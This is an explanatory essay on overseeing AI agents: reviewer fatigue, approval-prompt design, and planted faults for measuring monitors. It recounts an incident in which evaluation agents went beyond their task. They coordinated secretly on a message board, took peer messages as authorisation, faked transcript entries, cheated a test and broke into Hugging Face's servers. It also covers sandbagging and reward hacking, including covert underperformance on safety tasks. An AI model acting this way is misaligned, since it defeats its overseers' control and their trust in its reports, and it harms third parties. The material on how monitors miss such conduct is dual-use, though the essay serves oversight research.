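A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed silent defects in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but in one of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after. This pattern needs testing in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

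### People who monitor machines

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any that it missed. For some people, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

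After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. A machine that behaved the same way throughout was therefore enough to cause complacency, even if it wasn't excellent. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability.

Most users of coding agents approve prompts while trying to get something else done, which makes careful review harder. Someone whose only job for half an hour is to review an agent's actions might do much better. Even then, most of the actions they see will be harmless, and people are bad at spotting rare problems.

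When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the proportion of luggage images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and it affects professionals as well as students. Real searches are often for very rare things. In North America, for example, breast screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

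When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and need more evidence before they report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. One exception is the experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no such effect, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

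The prevalence effect may help explain why people did much better in another experiment on AI agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these, compared with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Unwanted actions were common in Yan's experiment, while each tester in Anthropic's saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's prompts also described every action in plain language. The two experiments differ in their people, tasks and dangers too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

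### Checks in cockpits and hospitals

Airlines require pilots to check their own work against checklists and to monitor each other. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He recorded 899 deviations from procedure, including minor ones, of which 194 involved checklists and 391 involved monitoring. The crews caught or discussed only 18% of the 899.

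Answering without looking was one of the most common problems with checklists. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Berman and Dismukes (2010) imagine a captain who glances over a panel of switches. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the captain looks at one dial and answers "Set", although a switch is in the wrong position. The scene resembles the August 2005 loss of a Helios Airways Boeing 737, which the article also describes. The autopilot kept that aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel.

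Many of the departures were trivial, and 89% of the departures in the flights that the researchers followed up had no visible consequence. A flight also contains so many steps that pilots probably got well under 1% of them wrong. But when a pilot left out a check, the other pilot hardly ever stepped in, and crews caught only one of 113 omitted verifications. Skipping a check usually does no harm, so crews don't learn to stop doing it.

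Rank also mattered. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman suggest finding ways to encourage first officers to speak up. A junior programmer asked to approve the work of a senior colleague's agent could also be reluctant to object.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. In 2005 Brian Toft and Hugh Mascie-Taylor described involuntary automaticity, in which health workers who repeat a check often enough start doing it without paying attention, even when they mean to be careful. Two signatures on a form therefore don't guarantee that both nurses were paying attention. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* distinguishes an independent check from one where the second nurse only confirms what the first has said.

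*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulated hospital room with planted drug errors, where staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which fewer than half did. It is not surprising, then, that a systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double checks prevent more errors than single ones. Most of the studies it compared hadn't established whether the second check was independent, so the review doesn't show that an independent double check is useless.

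### Why a second checker adds less than expected

If two independent reviewers each miss 40% of dangerous actions, only 16% should get past both. But each may relax because the other is there. If both then miss 60%, the pair will miss 36%, which is only slightly better than the 40% missed by one careful reviewer working alone. Once each of them misses more than about 63%, the pair does worse than that single reviewer.

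Two reviewers can also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's experiment gives a rare chance to measure this, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands separately. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

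The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a person who could veto the classifier would have cut the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers had been as good at catching these commands as the rest, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. The testers didn't know that a classifier was checking the same commands, and knowing this could have made them check even less.

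A second reviewer is more useful when they have different information from the first. If both read the same prompt, they will probably make the same judgment, but a colleague who opens the customer database may find that the agent's "test records" are real. It also helps if the second reviewer decides before seeing the first decision, especially when the first reviewer is their boss.

### Fewer and clearer decisions

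The most obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Its example compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much filtering helps. Suppose one action in a hundred is dangerous and a reviewer sees all hundred. If the reviewer catches it 17% of the time when it appears in the first half and 5% when it appears in the second, the average is 11%. Now suppose a filter passes on only 20 actions, and the dangerous one is among them 90% of the time. The reviewer is still fresh, so the chance of catching it rises to 0.9 × 0.17, or about 15%. The filter and reviewer together would still miss about 85% of dangerous actions, which is too many to depend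 on them.

So a shorter list isn't enough if the prompts stay as they are. In Yan's experiment, one group began by setting a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Yan assigned some of the later participants only to this group, so the groups weren't fully randomised.

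There is better evidence for changing what the prompt contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the filename looks ordinary, so nobody could tell from this request alone that the file contains the raw invoices.

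Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
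| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the benefit came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 points, with an interval from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain. The fuller prompts took at least twice as long to answer as the short description, which is fine for ten decisions a day but not for hundreds. Half the requests were unsafe, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain when almost all requests are harmless.

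Plans have a similar advantage, since they show where a series of steps is going. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts in commercial products mostly consist of a raw one-line command, while plans and file comparisons give the reviewer much more information. But an agent may depart from its plan, so irreversible steps still need separate approval.

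For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. They recommend that tools show whether an action is reversible and let users choose whether to refuse one action or a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned what to allow automatically from Anthropic's testers would learn to allow dangerous commands.

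### Planted faults

If reviewers miss dangerous actions because they rarely see them, an overseer can plant harmless fakes among the real actions. Experiments modeled on airport screening give this idea some support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only method that worked was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. This method also increased false alarms.

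Inserting a few test cases into the ordinary work may help less. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, describes the effect, which is people's tendency to miss rare targets, as particularly stubborn.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. Raising the share of dangerous-looking actions to 2% takes about 20 fakes, and raising it to 10% takes 110. At 10%, only one in 111 dangerous-looking actions is real, so a reviewer may start to assume that anything alarming is a test. That could do harm if the reviewer refuses the real one without reporting it or asking why the agent attempted it.

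A filter can raise the share of dangerous actions that reviewers see without adding fake ones. Even if only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in six of the actions that auto mode blocks would be dangerous, so a person who reviewed only blocked actions would find the dangerous ones much more easily. Somebody would still have to read a sample of the actions it allows.

It might be sensible to begin each review session with ten requests, several of them planted, and to tell the reviewer immediately which planted ones they missed. The planted requests would have to be impossible to execute, as in Anthropic's experiment. Feedback may be the most important part. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Every participant received this feedback, so some of the gain could have come from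 getting used to the tasks.

The same fakes can measure how attentive reviewers are, but a manager who uses the scores to judge staff may end up with reviewers who are good at spotting fakes, not necessarily real errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planted errors but warns that this monitoring is a kind of workplace surveillance.

### Confirmation, rotation and practice

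The cockpit observations suggest that confirming the critical item aloud or in writing also soon becomes a habit if the right answer is always the same word. Saying "set" takes no more attention than clicking "allow". It is probably better to ask for something that the reviewer can only find out by looking. Before an agent deletes branches, for instance, the reviewer could have to enter how many of them belong to other people. The prompt should not display the number, because reviewers will copy it.

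Mitchell and colleagues propose a related step, in which reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Neither idea has been tested with agents like Anthropic's, and both would become routine if developers attached them to every command. They make most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.

Rotating reviewers has weaker support than its popularity suggests. Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend it to keep habits from forming. But Dismukes and Berman found that crews on their first flight or first day together made substantially more deviations than other crews. A new reviewer may not have the habit of approving, but may also not know that the folder called "old" holds the company's live website. Short shifts and breaks avoid that problem because the same person comes back. They could prevent some of the decline after 50 prompts,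 but not the low rate at the start of a session.

Practice at the underlying work is more promising, at least for code. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers and didn't train anyone, so it can't show that an hour a week of unaided programming would help. It does suggest that experience with agents does little to make up for a lack of programming skill.

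### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents erode the abilities people need to oversee them. When an agent does the programming, its user gets less practice, follows the work less closely and becomes worse at judging it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. They also worry that a user who can't realistically supervise an agent may be unfairly blamed for what it does.

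There may also be a feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but don't test it. Their evidence for lost skills also comes mostly from other uses of AI and from people's own accounts.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a long series of an agent's actions as they happen. A more serious objection is that human review may no longer be the best safeguard. Anthropic's classifier caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers and isn't subject to fatigue. In Yan's experiment, a model chose which actions a third group would review. It passed on all seven unwanted actions,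 but people then approved 46% of them.

Those approvals weren't all mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 84% of that group allowed it, presumably because they were happy for the assistant to make it. A model can detect that the user never asked for the call, but only the user can decide whether they want it. This is a good reason to have software screen the commands and leave people the decisions that depend on what they want.

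The results also don't show that people are bad reviewers under all conditions. Anthropic tested people with the kind of prompt that Mitchell and colleagues criticise, and Hossain and colleagues more than halved unsafe approvals by changing the prompt. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but under auto mode these reviewers will have had less everyday practice at reviewing commands. A company that relies on them could set aside time for them to make some of those changes by hand, and to review others in a copy of the system where several of the agent's commands are wrong.

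## Finding out what the monitoring missed

A harmful action that gets past every check raises no alarm, so overseers have to look for what they missed. They can investigate after something goes wrong, or test their checks beforehand by planting faults. In July 2026 OpenAI had to investigate because agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

### Delegation through an unsanctioned channel

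The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and a weakness in it, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure what the models were capable of. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' transcripts and messages. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

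OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in a service that all the agents used to install software. Other agents found the request and replied. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages there, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

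About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the second agent became the main organiser. It reasoned that it should "build [a way to delegate], not own everything", then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from this organiser, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

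Some assignments were recruiting jobs. A recruiter looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something.

The organiser was an orchestrator in that it split up work and relied on what other agents reported back. However, it had not launched any of the agents it directed, so the usual safeguards on delegation did not apply, such as the check that Claude Code's auto mode runs on a brief when an orchestrator launches a subagent. Narrowing permissions at each handoff would not have helped much either, because every agent already had its own access and shared whatever it obtained.

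Agents also accepted permission from peers that had no authority to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Occasionally a veto worked. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

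The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to cheat. The agents had worked out their flags by an unintended route within hours. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They wanted to learn how the grader worked and thought data on Hugging Face might help. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

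### The signals that came before the alert

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were communicating. The table combines its two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What followed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the board existed |
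| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Heavy agent activity had brought down the shared service, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
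| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

Rebuilding the service in July erased the earlier message board as a side effect, but the agents had a new one the day after the evaluations resumed.

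The alarm on 27 June is the most troubling because the monitoring worked and the responders found the cause, but the run continued anyway. People at OpenAI had therefore noticed the agents' messages at least twice before 5 July, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know what the messages meant. The information was lost at a handoff between people, much as the mention of a fault can be dropped from a subagent's report before the report reaches the top orchestrator.

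The decisive alert, on 19 July, came from the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Responders connected the two when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Without that later activity, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

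OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to recognise these behaviours. If it then tested the system by replaying the same incident, the test was easy. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

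OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the accompanying summary it writes that they "should have".

### How much of this was inattention

Some of what happened at OpenAI resembles the human lapses in earlier sections. On 5 July the responders handled a compromised server in the familiar way: they shut it down, closed the security holes and restarted it. But agents meant to be isolated had also been working together, which was unfamiliar, and the routine for a compromised server probably has no step for that. This is a little like a capture error, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about the responders' thinking to be sure. On 27 June they may also have discounted strange network activity because they expected it from agents in a hacking test.

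Other failures had little to do with attention. OpenAI had not connected some monitors to these evaluations, so even more alert staff could not have acted on their warnings. A team did notice the message board in May, but OpenAI had no clear rules about when to escalate such a discovery or who could stop a run.

Inattention explains even less of the agents' behaviour. In an action slip, a person intends the right action but does something else, whereas many of these agents recognised that they were out of bounds and carried on. Fortune (2026) quoted a question from AI executives who pressed OpenAI for details in July: "How did it rationalize its behavior?" The transcripts answer this fairly directly. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

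Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew this. They found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. They ran this check on only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't give a reliable rate. A few agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical.

The organiser also knew what it had delegated, since its assignments were mostly about making cheating look legitimate. If its helpers had reported honestly, it would have learned only that the cheating was going well. Better briefs and more accurate reports help an orchestrator that is trying to do what the user wants, but they don't help much when the orchestrator and its helpers are pursuing the same forbidden goal. In that case, someone outside the group has to notice the cheating.

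None of the agents told anyone outside. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, including one that reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Developers could give agents a simple way to report a problem to a person. A single report on 9 July would have come two days before the break-in. But so few agents considered reporting that this shouldn't be the main safeguard.

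### Reading records that are too long for people

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 25 years to finish them.

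So they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed layers of subagents. For the main searches, the process had three stages:

1. A model went through every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions.
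3. The investigators read what they could of these write-ups and checked some of the passages themselves.

They ran 12 of these searches over the full set of transcripts. The whole investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, and the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Like an orchestrator, the investigators now depended on reports from agents whose work they mostly hadn't seen. They had several ways of checking those reports.

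To find out whether transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an agent search for the action that had posted each one. It found the action for 93 and the likely author of six more. The transcripts therefore seem to include nearly all the relevant agents, although one failure in 100 is also compatible with coverage of about 95%. An earlier version of this check had suggested that the investigators' first 285 or so transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then supplied a far more complete set.

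The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In about 139,000 tests of the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by around nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions for comparison.

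A third check used cases the investigators already knew about. Some agents had experimented with falsifying their transcripts, and a general search for deception missed this. A dedicated search later found the 96 transcripts with faked tool calls mentioned earlier, but missed at least one agent known to have faked some. The investigators therefore treat 96 as a minimum. All the faked entries they saw were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

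Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When an agent had given malicious code an innocent-looking description, the write-up did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

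GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they doubt they would have detected any. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check, although it may have been hard to arrange because the transcripts were confidential.

The investigators ran out of time to read much of the analysis from some searches, including those on large joint projects and team structures. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July. That stop slowed the attack more than any defender did. They think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people alone could not have covered this much material in the time available.

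### What the investigators were not asked to examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. That left out the message boards that agents used during training in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had handled its own inquiry. They could not run the research model that was mainly responsible.

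OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many others. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted computing credits but no payment. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

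These limits matter most for the missed signals. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but the account of what staff noticed in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI, which is still reviewing how it responded. The independent investigators can tell us a great deal about what the agents did but much less about why nobody stopped them.

### How reliably models audit other agents

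Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how far one model's account of another can be trusted. They asked five models to find misbehaviour that METR's human reviewers had already labelled in a collection of agent transcripts. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and around 80% of sandbagging (a model hiding how capable it is).

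Researchers produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling models to sabotage their work, then deleting the instruction from the transcript. Models that underperform without an instruction may be harder to catch. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the audit. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would have fixed that, but a tendency to refuse is still a drawback in an auditor.

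They conclude that models are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but aren't yet reliable enough for work that requires catching nearly every case. As with auto mode's blocks, most flags are false alarms when bad cases are rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, an auditor with these rates will flag 80 of them, miss 20 and wrongly flag 495 of the others.

The overall number of flags is still informative. If *d* is the share of bad transcripts that the auditor catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

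$$\text{share of bad transcripts} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{d - f}$$

Here the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts, and the formula gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the real rate were 5.5% rather than 5%, the same number of flags would mean that only about 0.3% of the transcripts were bad. To use the formula, an overseer has to measure *d* and *f* for the kind of misbehaviour in question, using cases where the answer is already known.

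### Planting faults to measure the miss rate

An overseer can create such cases by planting faults in subagents' work. The previous section considered planted requests as a way to keep reviewers attentive. Here the purpose is to measure the checks, and the procedure could be as follows:

1. List the types of fault that matter, such as a report that describes an unread file, a switched-off test, or a rule missing from a brief.
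2. Take finished work that somebody has checked carefully, and put one fault into each piece. Use a copy of the system, so that the fault can't do any harm.
3. Mix these pieces with ordinary work and send everything through the usual checks, without warning the people or models that carry them out.
4. Count a catch only if the check identified the planted fault, and not if it flagged the same transcript for some other reason.
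5. Count false alarms on the ordinary work too.

Suppose an overseer plants 60 faults and the monitor catches them all. Its miss rate may still be above zero. If the monitor misses a share *m* of such faults, and the 60 results are independent, the probability of catching all of them is

$$(1 - m)^{60}$$

The chance that the monitor catches all 60 faults falls to 5% when its miss rate, *m*, is about 4.9%. A perfect score would be quite unlikely at a higher miss rate, so the result supports a miss rate below about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When no faults are missed, dividing three by the number of faults gives a quick approximation of this limit. If the monitor had missed one of the 60, the limit would rise to about 7.7%.

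| Faults planted, all caught | Miss rate is probably below |
| -: | -: |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |

The limit applies only to faults like the ones in the test. Sixty cases of switched-off tests in similar programs are little evidence of how well the monitor catches unread files, and if the cases are near-copies of one another, they may count as only a few independent ones. If the overseer instead uses ten faults of each of six types, the limit for each type is 26%, even if the monitor catches all 60.

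Results by type can also reveal a weakness that the total hides. In this invented example, the overseer plants 20 faults of each of three types, and counts the orchestrator's catches separately from the monitor's:

| Planted fault | Orchestrator caught | Monitor caught | Neither caught |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Report describes a file the subagent never opened | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Subagent switched off a failing test | 4 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
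| Subagent did careless work but broke no rule | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Thirteen of the 60 faults (22%) got past both. That figure describes the whole system only if the three types are equally common in real work. If careless work makes up 80% of real faults and the other two types 10% each, about 42% will get through. A better monitor for rule-breaking would barely help, and somebody should re-check the quality of the work.

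The planted faults have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because people tend to plant faults they can easily describe. A developer who has used a set of faults to improve a monitor also needs new ones to test it, for the same reason that replaying the July incident is a weak test of OpenAI's improved monitoring.

Another way to plant a fault is to instruct a model to misbehave and see whether the monitor detects it. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concludes largely from such tests that models in the Astra class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. These tests measure what a model can hide when told to, but it may rarely try to hide anything in ordinary work.

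Planted tests cover only the types of fault that someone has thought of. A developer who had never imagined agents recruiting one another on a message board would not have planted an example. An overseer who reads some transcripts at random, with no list of faults in mind, may find new types, and each incident adds one to the list. After July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that these attempts could be over 100 times less frequent with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT than in the bare research set-up.

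### When a company reports on its own monitoring

Outsiders usually have to judge a company's monitoring from what the company publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several lesser kinds. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case they might behave better in tests than in real use.

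METR assessed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

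METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Companies can choose which examples to publish, which is a good reason to ask them for results on a complete set of planted faults. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change.

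Limited capabilities will become less reassuring as models improve, and they are less relevant to ordinary failures, which don't require a very capable model. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions finds little in a transcript of mediocre work, but an overseer can measure the difference by giving agents the same tasks under both descriptions and comparing their scores.
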